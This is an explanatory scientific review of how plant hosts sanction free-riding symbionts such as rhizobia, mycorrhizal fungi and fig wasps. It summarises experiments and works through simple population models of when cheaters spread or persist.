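Area is only a rough guide to reproduction. The researchers grew bacteria from 65 nodules and found a correlation of 0.37 between a nodule's size and the logarithm of its number of living bacteria, so size explained about 14% of the variation. They mention unpublished work in which a strain's area within a mixed nodule also correlated with its number of living cells. Area might also miss some sanctions. About 4% of the nodules on a typical plant did not glow, and none of the 14 that the researchers tried to culture yielded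 living bacteria. If the glow disappears when bacteria die, a shared nodule whose whole Fix− sector had died would look as if it held only the Fix+ strain.

The software could also have produced the difference by mistaking touching nodules for one mixed nodule, but this is unlikely to be the main cause. Since Fix+ nodules were twice as large as Fix− nodules, such pairs would make the Fix+ strain seem to occupy more space in shared nodules. If true mixed nodules were the same size as the average single-strain nodule and the strains divided them equally, touching pairs would have to make up about a third of the apparent mixed nodules to produce the 39% difference. But touching pairs would have produced a similar difference on plants with aphids, where Fix+ nodules were still larger, and the difference disappeared on those plants.

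The experiments also used different varieties of pea, although the wild and domesticated peas in *Managing Friends and Foes* gave similar results. The results most likely disagree because of the *dctA* mutation, the later harvest and the larger sample, but the published data cannot separate their effects. An experiment with the *nifH* mutant, swapped colours and several hundred mixed nodules at six weeks could show whether the difference in area comes from the plant or from the *dctA* mutant's impaired carbon import.

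### How much a free-rider gains by sharing

Underwood and colleagues argue that a free-rider gains little from sharing a nodule, because its presence leads the plant to sanction the whole nodule. Their counts at 28 days support this. A shared nodule held fewer undifferentiated bacteria than a nodule with only the Fix− strain, and some of those bacteria belonged to the companion strain. At that age, a free-rider therefore had fewer potential descendants in a shared nodule than in one of its own.

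However, the bacteria in a nodule with only the Fix− strain are about to starve, so the comparison could reverse if those in a shared nodule survive better. As a made-up example, suppose a nodule with only the Fix− strain holds 10 million undifferentiated bacteria at day 28, and 2% (200,000) survive until it breaks down. If a shared nodule holds 3 million, and 60% of them are Fix−, the strain has 1.8 million there. At the same survival rate, it leaves only 36,000 survivors, but if the milder penalty lets 20% survive, it leaves 360,000, nearly twice as many as it would alone. The result therefore depends on survival after day 28, which nobody has measured in shared pea nodules.

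The Fix+ strain would receive full support in a nodule of its own, but in a shared nodule it suffers the same penalty as the free-rider and, at 28 days, has fewer undifferentiated bacteria. A free-rider can therefore become more common relative to the Fix+ strain even if sharing does not increase the free-rider's own numbers. How much this helps it spread depends on how often strains share nodules and how severe the intermediate penalty is.

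A free-rider that fills only a small part of a nodule may also avoid the penalty. Underwood and colleagues limit their claim to nodules in which it makes up a substantial proportion of the bacteroids. If output is proportional to the fixing strain's share, a nodule that is one-third Fix− would deliver about 67% of the normal amount. That is the highest output Underwood and Poole found peas would sanction when the plants also had the Fix+ strain. A nodule that is one-tenth Fix− would deliver 90%, and no one has tested whether peas respond to such a small shortfall. The penalty may also weaken on plants with few good nodules, as it did for the intermediate strain, though Underwood and Poole did not test this with shared nodules.

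Whether bacteria survive until their nodule dies can greatly affect the next generation. According to *An evolutionary perspective on increasing net benefits to crops from symbiotic microbes*, bacteria released from dying soybean nodules can increase the soil population up to 200-fold. In another soybean study it cites, a strain that occupied only 7% of nodules became ten times as abundant in soil where the nodules died naturally as in soil where researchers had removed the plants beforehand. A fivefold difference remained for five years. Even counting the bacteria at nodule death would miss some losses. Denison and colleagues point out that bacteria that escape slowly or are eaten by predators may never recolonise the soil.

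## Testing whether a plant can single out fungi mixed in one root

A nodule or a fig has a wall around it, so a host can at least cut off the whole structure. Most land plants also trade with arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, which have no such boundary. These fungi grow as fine threads through the root and out into the soil, where they gather phosphorus and other minerals. Inside some root cells, a thread branches into a tree-like structure called an arbuscule, where the plant receives minerals and supplies sugars and fats in return. A plant can have several fungal partners at once (Kiers and van der Heijden 2006, *Mutualistic stability in the arbuscular mycorrhizal symbiosis*).

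A plant could send less carbon to half of its root system, to a short length of root or to one arbuscule. If a good and a poor fungus share the length of root, cutting its supply affects both, as a whole-module sanction would. Only a response at the arbuscule could cut off the poor fungus and still feed the good one. Even that might do the poor fungus little harm, because threads connect each arbuscule to the rest of the fungus. Korai, Korai and colleagues (2026) point out in *From invitation to eviction* that losing one arbuscule does not remove the fungus from the root. A fungus can also live on several plants at once, so it may have other sources of carbon.

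### Onions with divided roots

Bever, Richardson and colleagues (2009), in *Preferential allocation to beneficial symbiont with spatial structure maintains mycorrhizal mutualism*, divided each wild onion's roots between two adjoining pots. They used two fungi from the same North Carolina field as the onions. One, an undescribed species they call *Glomus* "white", made the onions grow larger. The onions grew no better with the other, *Gigaspora margarita*, than with no fungus.

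The team first traced carbon in 24 plants whose roots were split between two pots, one with *Glomus* and the other with *Gigaspora*. After nine weeks, they exposed the leaves to radioactive carbon dioxide for 30 minutes, then harvested six plants at each of four times. Two hours after exposure, over 80% of the radioactive carbon was still in the leaves, and neither pot had received more than the other. Over the next four days, more of it reached the roots and fungal threads on the *Glomus* side than on the *Gigaspora* side. The roots in the two pots weighed about the same, so the difference did not come from extra root growth on the *Glomus* side.

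A second experiment tested whether the better fungus also reproduced more. Some onions had the fungi in separate pots, while others had a mixture in both pots, with the same total amount of each fungus per plant. Onion roots die back at the end of the season, which forces the fungi to make spores. The researchers multiplied each fungus's spore count by its average spore size to get its total spore volume. They then repeated the test with a prairie onion from Indiana and two prairie fungi that both help the plant, one more than the other.

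| | Wild onion | Prairie onion |
|---|---|---|
| Better fungus | *Glomus* "white" | *Scutellospora fulgida* |
| Poorer fungus | *Gigaspora margarita* | *Glomus claroideum* |
| Duration | 6 months | 9 months |
| Plants set up with fungi apart | 26 | 36 |
| Plants set up with fungi mixed | 13 | 12 |
| Larger spore volume when apart | Better fungus | Better fungus |
| Larger spore volume when mixed | Poorer fungus | Poorer fungus |

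Mixing the fungi reversed their ranking in both onions, though the shift was smaller in the prairie onion (*p* = 0.04). Bever and colleagues infer that the plants do not control carbon at the scale of single arbuscules.

That inference goes beyond their carbon measurements, which covered only plants whose fungi were kept apart. In the mixed pots, they measured spores instead. The plants may have sent extra carbon to the better fungus there too, but not enough to offset its weakness as a competitor. Separating the fungi both lets the plant feed one side more and stops the fungi from competing for the same stretch of root. The spore volumes cannot show how much each effect contributed.

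Later work suggests the plant's response does matter. In *Spatial structure within root systems moderates stability of Arbuscular Mycorrhizal mutualism*, Hopkins, Richardson and Bever (2022) ran three experiments that varied how mixed the fungi were at the start and how easily they could spread. The better fungus again did best when the two started apart, and the poorer one when they started mixed. These effects were strongest when the fungi could not spread easily and the host could discriminate between them. If separation helped the better fungus only by sparing it from competition, the host's ability to discriminate should have made little difference.

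### Tracing carbon to fungi in the same root

Kiers, Duhamel and colleagues (2011), in *Reciprocal rewards stabilize cooperation in the mycorrhizal symbiosis*, measured carbon when fungi shared a root system, which the onion study had not done. They grew *Medicago truncatula* with three closely related species of *Glomus* competing on one root system. *G. intraradices* readily delivers phosphorus, while *G. aggregatum* and *G. custos* deliver less.

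Measuring the label in a piece of root cannot show which fungus received it if several live there. The team therefore examined the fungi's RNA, which differs in sequence between species. MykoWeb's *Fair Trade Fungi* describes the steps. The researchers gave the plants carbon dioxide made with carbon-13, a heavy but non-radioactive form of carbon. The plants turned it into sugars, and fungi that received those sugars built the heavy carbon into new RNA. The researchers extracted RNA from the roots, used short matching pieces of DNA to separate each species' RNA, and measured how much carbon-13 it contained. *G. intraradices* had the highest proportion. The Newswise press release *Study explores the roots of cooperation between plants and fungi* adds that the reward works "on a very small spatial scale".

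This is the best evidence that a plant can favour one fungus among several in the same root system, but it has two gaps. First, the extraction destroys information about where each fungus was. The species might have occupied separate patches a few millimetres or centimetres long, and the plant might have fed the better patches. Second, a fast-growing fungus may draw in more sugar and make more RNA regardless of what it delivers to the plant.

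Kiers and colleagues addressed the second gap by varying the phosphorus supply within a single species. They grew roots and fungi in a dish with separate compartments and gave phosphate to only some of the fungi. *G. intraradices* received more carbon when it had phosphate than when it had none, so its advantage was not just a fixed property of the species. But the compartments kept the fungi with and without phosphate apart, so the test doesn't show whether carbon supply also depends on phosphorus when fungi are mixed in one root. The RNA test showed that mixed fungi received unequal amounts of carbon, but not that the difference depended on phosphorus.

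### When mixing helps the better fungus

In *Spatial structure and interspecific cooperation*, Verbruggen, El Mouden and colleagues found the opposite of the onion result. They followed closely related fungi on plant roots over several generations, and mixing the soil increased the relative success of the more cooperative species.

They argue that the effect of mixing depends on how finely the host directs its rewards. If a plant can feed only large parts of its root system, mixing lets a poor fungus share the carbon that a good one attracts. If the plant can direct carbon more finely, mixing can work against the poor fungus by bringing good fungi within reach of more roots. In unmixed soil, some roots may meet only poor fungi, and the plant has nothing better to feed there. Peas likewise support a mediocre rhizobium when they have no better one.

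So onions may direct carbon less finely than *Medicago*. But Bever's team compared fungi from different genera, which probably differ in how fast they colonise roots and how they spread, as well as in what they deliver. *Gigaspora* might outcompete *Glomus* in a shared pot for reasons unrelated to what it saves by delivering less. The prairie experiment somewhat weakens this objection, because there the poorer partner was a *Glomus* species and it still did better in the mixture. However, if competitive strength were unrelated to service, the poorer partner would be the stronger competitor in both pairs a quarter of the time by chance. Nearly identical strains, like those used for nodules, would make a cleaner test.

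The studies also measured different things, and both results could be true of the same plant. Suppose a root sends 60 units of carbon to the better fungus and 40 to the poorer one. If the better fungus uses half of its carbon to gather and deliver phosphorus, it has 30 units left for growth and spores, while the poorer one has all 40 if it uses none for phosphorus. Carbon tracing would show that the plant favours the better fungus, even though a spore count would show more spores from the poorer one.

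Soil may account for some of the variation too. Ji and Bever (2016), in *Plant preferential allocation and fungal reward decline with soil phosphorus*, report that plants favour the better fungus less when the soil already supplies phosphorus. This fits the smaller shift in the prairie onion, whose soil contained 226 parts per million of phosphorus, compared with 29 in the North Carolina soil. Carbon supply might matter as well. Werner, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Tracking plant preference for higher-quality mycorrhizal symbionts under varying CO2 conditions*, report that the more beneficial fungus became relatively more abundant over several plant generations as carbon dioxide rose.

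How much a fungus provides to a plant can also depend on whether the plant has another fungal partner. In *Options of partners improve carbon for phosphorus trade*, Argüello, O'Brien and colleagues (2016) gave plants with divided roots two fungi that differed in cooperativeness. The less cooperative fungus delivered more phosphorus when the plant also had the other species. Researchers who rank fungi by growing each one alone may therefore misjudge how much a poor partner delivers when it shares a plant with another fungus.

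### Feeding the root or feeding the fungus

Many trees have ectomycorrhizal fungi, which coat the root tips and stay outside the plant's cells. Each coated tip is a separate site, somewhat like a nodule. In *Plant-mediated partner discrimination in ectomycorrhizal mutualisms*, Bogar, Peay and colleagues (2019) tested two tree species with divided roots.

Bogar and colleagues grew larch seedlings with three species of the fungus *Suillus*, either alone or with a second species on the other half of the roots. *S. spectabilis* colonised 34.7% of the root tips it could reach when it was the only fungus, but 0.9% when the other half had a rival. It also appeared only in the last one to three weeks of the 20-week experiment. Yet seedlings with only *S. spectabilis* weighed 1.26 grams on average, against 1.27 or 1.29 grams for those with either of the other fungi, so the plants had no obvious poor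 service to punish. Bogar and colleagues think the most likely cause is signals exchanged before colonisation. The rival fungi may also have triggered an immune response throughout the root system that only *S. spectabilis* could not withstand. When a fungus nearly disappears in the presence of a rival, the reason may therefore not be that it delivers less to the plant.

The second experiment removed differences between fungi by giving each pine seedling a single genetic strain of *Suillus brevipes* on both halves of its roots. The researchers buried mesh bags of casein, a nitrogen-rich milk protein, on one side, both sides or neither, then traced carbon-13 from the leaves. Plants with casein on one side sent more carbon to that side, and the more the two sides differed in nitrogen content, the more they differed in carbon.

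The same relationship held in seedlings without any fungus. A plant may therefore send carbon to whichever roots bring in nitrogen, without any special way of judging its partners. Such a plant would reward a fungus that supplied nitrogen if that fungus had a root tip to itself. But if two fungi shared the tip, the extra carbon would go to the whole tip, and a free-rider there could take some.

The evidence from roots with fungi is limited, though. Only four of the seedlings with casein on one side yielded enough fungus-coated root tips to analyse. Plants with casein on one side differed significantly from those with casein on both sides (*p* = 0.028) but not from those with none (*p* = 0.17). Roots could also grow into the mesh bags and take up nitrogen themselves. Because the two halves of each root system were in separate pots, the experiment shows only that pines can treat those halves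 differently.

Mayerhofer (2021), in *Recently photoassimilated carbon and fungus-delivered nitrogen are spatially correlated*, suggests that the mechanism that feeds foraging roots could also feed foraging fungal threads, which would make the plant's control much finer. But finding carbon and nitrogen in the same spot cannot show that the plant sent the carbon there in response to the nitrogen, because the fungus moves both through its own threads.

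### Down to the single arbuscule

Plants break down individual arbuscules. In *Medicago truncatula* mutants that lack PT4, a protein that takes up phosphate from the fungus, arbuscules do not persist normally, possibly because the plant dismantles any arbuscule that brings in no phosphate. However, the defect in these mutants is in the plant, and Korai and colleagues caution that such results do not show that plants detect how much a fungus contributes.

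To test whether a plant can single out one fungus in a mixed root, researchers would have to measure how much phosphate arrives at one arbuscule, how the plant responds there and how long that arbuscule lasts. To call the response a sanction, they would also have to show that it makes the poorer fungus grow or reproduce less. Korai and colleagues, who reviewed the field in September 2026, conclude that plants' evaluation of single arbuscules "remains insufficiently demonstrated".

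Even if the plant had perfect control at this scale, a fungus that never delivers phosphorus would still gain some carbon. As Bever (2015) notes in *Preferential allocation, physio-evolutionary feedbacks, and the stability and environmental patterns of mutualism*, the plant has to build the exchange site and supply some carbon before any phosphorus arrives.

Root fungi are often less mixed in the field than in a stirred laboratory pot. Christian and Bever (2018), in *Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms*, cite field studies in which arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi were clustered even at extremely small scales. A plant that can direct carbon only to a length of root might still favour the better fungus if that fungus occupies most of that length. Ploughing breaks up such clusters, and Bever and colleagues expect it to favour poorer fungi. If a crop directs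 carbon as finely as Verbruggen and colleagues propose, ploughing could instead favour better fungi.

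## Calculating whether free-riders spread, and what a host can change

Free-riders that escape sanctions in shared modules can still die out, because the host starves the modules that free-riders occupy alone. Whether they spread depends on how their gains from sharing compare with their losses when alone. A small model can compare the two and show which measurements decide the outcome. It is only an illustration, and its values are invented except where a source is named.

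### A module with one or two founders

Suppose each module has one or two founders, and a founder shares its module with probability *β*. This is the fraction of founders that share, not the fraction of modules. A module with only cooperators produces 1 unit of offspring in total, and two founders of the same type split their module's output equally. Three more numbers describe what happens when free-riders are present:

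| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *r* | Output of a module with only free-riders | 0.3 |
| *m* | Output of a module with one founder of each type | 1 |
| *s* | The free-rider's share of that mixed module | 0.6 |

While free-riders are rare, nearly all their companions are cooperators. A free-rider then leaves *r* offspring when alone and *ms* when sharing, while a cooperator leaves 1 when alone and ½ when sharing. Free-riders spread if

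(1 − *β*)*r* + *βms* > (1 − *β*) + *β*/2,

which is the same as

*β*(*ms* − ½) > (1 − *β*)(1 − *r*).

The left side is the free-rider's advantage in shared modules, and the right side is its disadvantage when alone. If no founders share, as in the *Mimosa* simulation, a free-rider spreads only if it does better alone than a cooperator does. If *ms* is ½ or less, a free-rider cannot spread, no matter how common sharing is.

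With the example values, a rare free-rider spreads only if *β* exceeds 0.875. This threshold lies between the sharing rates that Jandér and colleagues report for wasps in *Ficus nymphaeifolia* (76%) and *F. popenoei* (93%). At 0.76, a rare free-rider averages 0.528 offspring against a cooperator's 0.620, so it dies out. At 0.93, it averages 0.579 against 0.535, so it spreads. If the host cuts the output of mixed modules to 0.8, *ms* is 0.48 and the free-rider cannot spread at any *β*.

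Most measurements of nodules imply much less sharing, with between 4% and 33% of founders sharing a nodule. When a third of founders share, even a free-rider that took the whole output of every mixed nodule would need an *r* above 0.75 to spread. A sanction that reduces lone free-riders' offspring by a quarter would therefore stop it from spreading.

In the model, two founders together produce no more than one would alone. If they produced twice as much, a founder would lose nothing by sharing, and the threshold in the example would fall from 0.875 to 0.78, which is still between the sharing rates of the two figs.

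### Why free-riders stop short of taking over

Free-riders that spread when rare do not necessarily replace the cooperators. As they become more common, more of them share a module with another free-rider. In the example, each free-rider in such a pair gets 0.15 (half of 0.3), instead of 0.6 beside a cooperator. Cooperators also do worse beside a free-rider, but they lose less, dropping from 0.5 to 0.4.

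If *x* is the fraction of founders that are free-riders and *β* is 0.93, the averages are 0.579 − 0.4185*x* for a free-rider and 0.535 − 0.093*x* for a cooperator. They are equal when *x* is about 0.14. Free-riders increase below that level and decrease above it, so the population settles at about 14% free-riders. The level is this low because free-riders have only a small advantage when rare, and they do much worse when paired with each other. It would be even lower if founders of the same type tended to enter the same module, for example because bacteria grow in patches.

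This balance depends on how the host treats a mixed module. The free-rider's advantage shrinks as *x* rises only if *m* is greater than (1 + *r*)/2, halfway between the outputs of an all-free-rider module and an all-cooperator one (0.65 in the example). If *m* is exactly halfway, both averages fall at the same rate, so one type wins outright. If *m* is lower, each type does relatively better the more common it is, and the winner can depend on which type was common at the start.

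Steidinger and Bever (2016), in *Host discrimination in modular mutualisms*, found the same requirement in a more general model, in which hosts differ in the number of founders per module. Cooperators and exploiters could coexist through sharing only if the host's extra support was a saturating function of the number of cooperators, so that the first cooperator in a module brought in most of the reward and later ones added little. The larger tree in the two-wasp experiment seems to have behaved this way, since one pollinator was about as good as two. Peas appear to give shared nodules an intermediate level of support. If that level were exactly halfway, sharing alone could not keep both types of rhizobia in the population.

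Steidinger (2015) reports in a conference abstract that when service is costly, exploiters tend to win inside mixed modules, while preferential support gives cooperators an advantage between modules. As the number of founders per module rises, the host has to allocate more of its resources preferentially to keep as many cooperators. When Steidinger and Bever applied their model to published fig data, its predictions were close to the proportion of pollen-free wasps in the field. This result is encouraging but supports the model only modestly, because other processes could produce the same proportion.

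### When service varies by degree

Real rhizobia do not simply fix nitrogen or fail to. Fujita, Aoki and Kawaguchi (2014), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Nitrogen Fixation in the Legume–Rhizobia Symbiosis*, modelled strains whose fixation activity can take any value from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, a strain with activity *x* grows at a relative rate of

(1 + *bx̄*)(1 − *cx*),

where *x̄* is the average activity in all the plant's nodules, *b* is the strength of the benefit and *c* is the strength of the cost. Every strain on the plant enjoys the first factor, but each pays for its own fixation through the second.

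If a plant has *n* nodules, a strain that fixes a little more raises the plant's average by only 1/*n* of that amount. Fixation can therefore evolve from a population of non-fixers only if *c* is less than *b*/*n*. With five nodules and *b* = 3, the limit is 0.6. Full fixation evolves only if *c* is below about 0.13, and values of *c* between these two limits lead to a uniform population of partial fixers.

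Non-fixers and full fixers can also coexist in this model, but only if each additional unit of fixation takes fewer resources than the one before. A partial fixer then uses almost as many resources as a full fixer, so strains at the two extremes do better than those in the middle. In some of these cases the fixers depend on the non-fixers. When Fujita and colleagues removed the non-fixers from the simulation, the remaining strains gradually lost their ability to fix nitrogen.

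The researchers then let two strains share some of the nodules. Sharing always weakened selection for fixation, but it did not always favour non-fixers:

| Strength of the cost | When few nodules are mixed | When more nodules are mixed | Mixed nodules at the change | Founders that share at the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | All strains fix fully | Non-fixers and fixers coexist | 21.7% | 36% |
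| 0.4 | Non-fixers and fixers coexist | All strains fix partially, or none fix | 21.2% | 35% |

The last column converts the fraction of nodules into a fraction of founders. At the higher cost, distinct cheaters disappear because the fixers they lived beside have disappeared too, so the plant is no better off. The percentages apply only to the chosen costs and benefits, so they do not predict a threshold for real legumes.

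The model cannot represent a plant that sanctions only whole nodules. Fujita and colleagues treat a sanction as a lower cost of fixation, and the same cost determines how two strains divide a nodule. A stronger sanction therefore helps the better strain inside shared nodules as well as between nodules.

Friesen and Mathias (2010) asked why ineffective rhizobia exist. Their earlier conference abstract, *Trade-offs repel temptation* (Mathias and Friesen 2007), starts from a trade-off in which a rhizobium that fixes nitrogen has less energy to store for its own survival. In the 2010 model, as *Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms* summarises it, more frequent co-infection lets less effective strains exploit more effective ones, which makes the population more likely to diversify. Fujita and colleagues instead found that sharing moved the range of costs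 over which the two types coexist towards lower costs but hardly changed its width. Whether more sharing produces more free-riders may therefore depend on the cost of fixation, which is hard to measure in a working nodule.

### Mutants or successful free-riders in Panama's figs

Free-riders can be present without any advantage. Each free-riding line soon dies out, but mutation keeps producing new ones. If a fraction *u* of births are new free-riders, and free-riders leave a fraction *d* fewer offspring than cooperators, their share of the population settles near *u*/*d*. For example, if one birth in a thousand is a new free-rider and free-riders leave 40% fewer offspring, they make up about 0.25% of the population.

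Jandér and Steidinger (2017), in *Why mutualist partners vary in quality*, tested whether mutation or a benefit from cheating better explains the pollen-free wasps of Panama. They used theory and field data to calculate the mutation rate, or the advantage from cheating, that would produce the observed proportions of these wasps. Reasonable mutation rates could account for the proportions in figs with strong sanctions. In figs with weak sanctions, the required mutation rate was implausibly high for a single gene, but the required advantage was within the expected range.

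*Is it sometimes OK to cheat?* (2017), a summary from the Smithsonian Tropical Research Institute, reports that mutation could account for the pollen-free wasps in three of the four species studied. In the fourth, pollen-free wasps might have an advantage because they carry less weight, so they may fly farther and be more likely to find a fig.

The two-founder model gives a rough idea of why the species differ. Suppose pollen-free wasps reach a fig *a* times as often as pollen carriers do. Suppose also that the two types split a shared fig equally, as they did on average in the larger part of the *F. nymphaeifolia* experiment, and that the fig loses no offspring by having only one pollinator. Pollen-free wasps then spread if

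*a*[(1 − *β*)*r* + *β*/2] > (1 − *β*) + *β*/2.

The table applies this calculation to the measured sharing rates and the estimated success of a lone pollen-free wasp, an estimate that includes the effect of her daughters' smaller size.

| Fig species | Wasps that share a fig | Success of a lone pollen-free wasp | Advantage in reaching figs that she would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F. popenoei* | 93% | 63% | 1.05 times |
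| *F. nymphaeifolia* | 76% | 3% | 1.6 times |
| *F. obtusifolia* | 29% | 29% | 2.4 times |
| *F. citrifolia* | 48% | 0.1% | 3.2 times |

A wasp could plausibly reach 5% more figs by travelling without pollen, but probably not two or three times as many. In *F. popenoei*, an advantage of about 7% would keep pollen-free wasps at the 5% frequency that researchers found there. If two wasps together produced more offspring than one, all four figures would be lower, but their order would stay the same. The calculation assumes an equal split in all four species, although researchers have traced offspring to their mothers in only one.

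Neither explanation is well established for *F. popenoei*. Nobody has measured whether its pollen-free wasps reach more figs. The case against mutation also assumes that only one gene is involved, but a wasp has to gather, store and place pollen, and damage to any of several genes might stop her. The more such genes there are, the more plausible a high overall mutation rate becomes.

### Two other ways for poor partners to persist

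Rhizobia also show signs of repeated mutation. The Molecular Ecologist's *Microbial mutualists parted ways with this host plant* (2020) describes a survey of 85 *Bradyrhizobium* strains associated with *Acmispon strigosus* across California. On the family tree, strains that fixed no nitrogen or formed no nodules were scattered among good partners, so rhizobia must have lost these abilities several times independently. The researchers' interpretation is that strains benefit from the loss in the short term but disappear over the longer term.

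The family tree is better evidence that poor strains disappear than that they benefit from free-riding. They would also appear as scattered, recent branches if mutation kept producing them and selection steadily removed them. Fujita and colleagues distinguished this possibility from a real advantage by switching off mutation in their simulations after non-fixers had appeared. The non-fixers stayed if they had an advantage and otherwise vanished at once. Researchers cannot switch off mutation in a field, but they could follow marked strains over several seasons to see whether a poor strain increases when it is rare.

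Free-riders may persist through competition between strains, even without shared modules or new mutations. In *Carbon allocation and competition maintain variation in plant root mutualisms*, Christian and Bever divide the plant's carbon into two supplies. The plant uses construction carbon to build the site of exchange before it can assess its partner, then directs reward carbon towards the better partner. A poor partner does better on construction carbon because it uses no resources to provide a service, while a good partner can do better on reward carbon.

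Coexistence is possible if providing the service has a cost and

*f* > *Bz*/(*B* − *D*),

where *f* is the fraction of the reward carbon that the plant keeps from the poor partner, *B* is the highest possible birth rate, *D* is the death rate and *z* is the fraction of its births that the good partner gives up. With *B* = 1, *D* = 0.2 and *z* = 0.4, for example, *f* has to exceed 0.5. Even then, the outcome depends on the ratio of the two supplies. If nearly all the carbon goes into construction, the poor partner wins, and if nearly all of it is reward, the good one does.

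The model treats both supplies as continuous, which suits a root system that keeps growing. This assumption fits fig wasps less well, because a fig opens to wasps only once.

*Preferential allocation of benefits and resource competition among recipients allows coexistence* describes a related model with two carbon supplies and two symbionts. The model predicts that coexistence should be common and that good partners should become relatively more abundant as the host's need for them grows. This prediction would help distinguish the explanations. If sharing protects poor partners, they should become rarer in modules with single founders, even if the plant's needs stay the same. If construction carbon supports them, they should persist in those modules, and fertiliser should increase their share. These processes can act together, so evidence for one does not exclude the others.

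### Which number should the host change?

Each term in the two-founder model corresponds to something a host might do. In the example at *β* = 0.93, free-riders reach 14%. The table gives the smallest change in each term that would stop a rare free-rider from spreading in that example if everything else stayed the same.

| Host response | Change that would stop a rare free-rider |
|---|---|
| Admit fewer founders per module | *β* falls from 0.93 to below 0.875 |
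| Turn free-riders away at entry | The host excludes about 8% of them |
| Penalise mixed modules | *m* falls from 1 to below 0.92 |
| Single out the free-rider in a mixed module | *s* falls from 0.60 to below 0.55 |
| Penalise the free-rider's own modules more | No change in *r* is enough |

In the last row, free-riders would still spread to about 5% of the population even if the host killed every lone free-rider (*r* = 0), because so few of them live alone. A host whose partners nearly always share modules therefore gains little by punishing failed modules more harshly. It has to change which symbionts get in or what happens in mixed modules.

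The required changes are small because the example's free-rider has only a small advantage. If it took 80% of a mixed module, the host would have to exclude about 30% of free-riders, or cut *m* to below 0.69. Moderate responses can also work in combination. In the original example, excluding 4% of free-riders and reducing the output of mixed modules by 4% would together be just enough.

Admitting fewer founders is a drawback when the host needs several. *F. racemosa* trees, for instance, drop many of the figs that only one wasp enters. Legumes may instead be able to form fewer nodules. In Fujita and colleagues' model, this gives each strain a larger share of the benefit from its own fixation, so cooperation evolves more easily. Fixers and non-fixers did not coexist when a plant had a single nodule. A real plant would have to balance this advantage against the nitrogen it loses by having fewer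 nodules.

Selection at entry works against free-riders whether they would infect a host alone or share the infection, because a strain that never gets in leaves no offspring. Montoya, Wendlandt and colleagues (2023) looked for such selection in *Acmispon wrangelianus*, a wild relative of the legume in the California survey, in *Hosts winnow symbionts with multiple layers of absolute and conditional discrimination mechanisms*. They made red- and green-labelled versions of eight natural *Mesorhizobium* strains, which ranged from useless to very helpful. They then tested all 28 possible pairs on plants, using equal amounts of the two strains in each pair.

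The strain that helped the plant more usually formed more of the nodules. The identities of the two strains explained about 90% of the variation in how they divided the nodules. Most of this came from consistent differences between strains, as strong competitors tended to beat every rival, but about 4 percentage points came from particular pairings. A strain's growth rate in culture did not predict its success.

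Montoya and colleagues also compared the weight of plants given each pair of strains with the average of the weights of plants given either strain alone. The more nodules the better strain occupied, the more the plant's weight exceeded that average. However, two useless strains formed few or no nodules when paired with better ones, and the researchers acknowledge that these pairings may account for much of the result.

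Better strains also had more living bacteria in nodules they occupied alone and made up a larger share of the bacteria in mixed nodules. Montoya and colleagues conclude that the host filters its partners at entry, between nodules and within them. The evidence for filtering within nodules is the least certain. Each analysis compared only eight strain averages. The strains that did well in mixed nodules also tended to do well alone, so they might simply grow better inside nodules, whatever the plant does. The evidence for filtering at entry is also uncertain, because the experiment could not separate the plant's choice from competition between the bacteria.

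Peas, by contrast, admitted a non-fixing mutant as readily as its fixing parent, probably because both gave the right signals. Natural strains that have long been poor partners may also differ in their signals. If so, selection at entry could keep out established free-riders but not new mutants, which only a later sanction could deal with.

Penalising the whole mixed module works against new mutants too, because the host responds to output and does not need to recognise the strain. But it also harms the cooperator. In the example, a cooperator beside a free-rider leaves 0.4 offspring when *m* is 1 and 0.32 when *m* is 0.8. The host may also lose some of the service it was receiving, such as the seeds in a half-pollinated fig. Penalising only the free-rider avoids both losses, provided the host can direct the saved resources to the cooperator.

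### Partners that punish each other

A host does not have to single out a free-rider if the free-rider's companion does. Jandér and colleagues, citing 2008 work by Bshary, Grutter and other researchers, discuss pairs of cleaner fish (*Labroides dimidiatus*) that serve a larger client fish. When one cleaner bites the client, the client leaves both, although it could in principle chase the one that bit it. Leaving both is equivalent to a whole-module sanction. The male cleaner's punishment of a cheating female is equivalent to a sanction on one occupant, and seems to be why pairs cheat less often than single cleaners.

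In the model's terms, the client lowers *m* and the male lowers the female's share of any gain. Because the client's sanction is imprecise, the male also loses food when the female drives a client away, which may give him a reason to lower her share. A host that could spare the innocent partner would remove that reason.

This arrangement requires a partner that can notice cheating, punish the cheater and benefit if she behaves better later. Cleaner fish meet all three conditions because a pair serves one client after another. A fig wasp does not, because she dies inside the fig while the tree's response is still developing. Rhizobia can produce toxins that harm competing bacteria, but a toxin that kills any unrelated strain would help a free-rider as much as a cooperator. It would work as policing only if good partners were more likely than poor ones to carry it.

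### What precision costs

According to Jandér and colleagues, Friesen and Mathias's model implies that a host with several partners always benefits from more precise sanctions. Jandér and colleagues add that precision may itself have drawbacks for the host. Whether the host benefits overall should then depend on how often partners share a module, how common and how harmful cheating is, and how much the host loses by sanctioning whole modules instead.

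The share of mixed modules depends strongly on how common free-riders are. If founders meet at random and a fraction *x* of them are free-riders, 2*x*(1 − *x*) of the two-founder modules are mixed. Only 0.3% of the wasps in *F. nymphaeifolia* carry no pollen, so about 6 in 1,000 two-wasp figs should be mixed. In *F. popenoei*, where 5% carry none, the figure is about 95 in 1,000. An *F. nymphaeifolia* tree would therefore rarely benefit from being able to sanction single flowers.

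Effective sanctions can thus remove the benefit of keeping them. In their 2006 model, Foster and Kokko let hosts' choosiness and symbionts' cooperation evolve together. Choosy hosts leave so few poor symbionts that choosing no longer benefits the host, and cooperation may then become unstable. Choice can persist if each generation brings new variation among the symbionts. Mutation may therefore help sanctions persist, as well as producing free-riders.

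In *The Coexistence of Hosts with Different Abilities to Discriminate against Cheater Partners*, Steidinger and Bever (2014) proposed another answer, based on differences between hosts. In their model, "giver" hosts take the full benefit of a good partner and the full harm of a cheater, while discriminating hosts gain less and lose less. In the paper's numerical example, a giver gains 5 from a good partner and loses 2 to a cheater, while a discriminator gains 1.67 and loses 0.67. Discriminators do better than givers when fewer than 29% of the partners are good. Cheaters do worse than good partners when more than 60% of the hosts discriminate.

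These conditions produce a cycle in which discriminators reduce the number of cheaters, which allows givers to increase, and the givers then allow cheaters to recover. Givers also benefit from the good partners that discriminators promote, without having to discriminate themselves. Investing in precision has the same weakness, because when one tree stops a free-rider, its neighbours also face one fewer. The cycles in the model neither grow nor fade, so in a finite population chance events could eventually eliminate one of the types.

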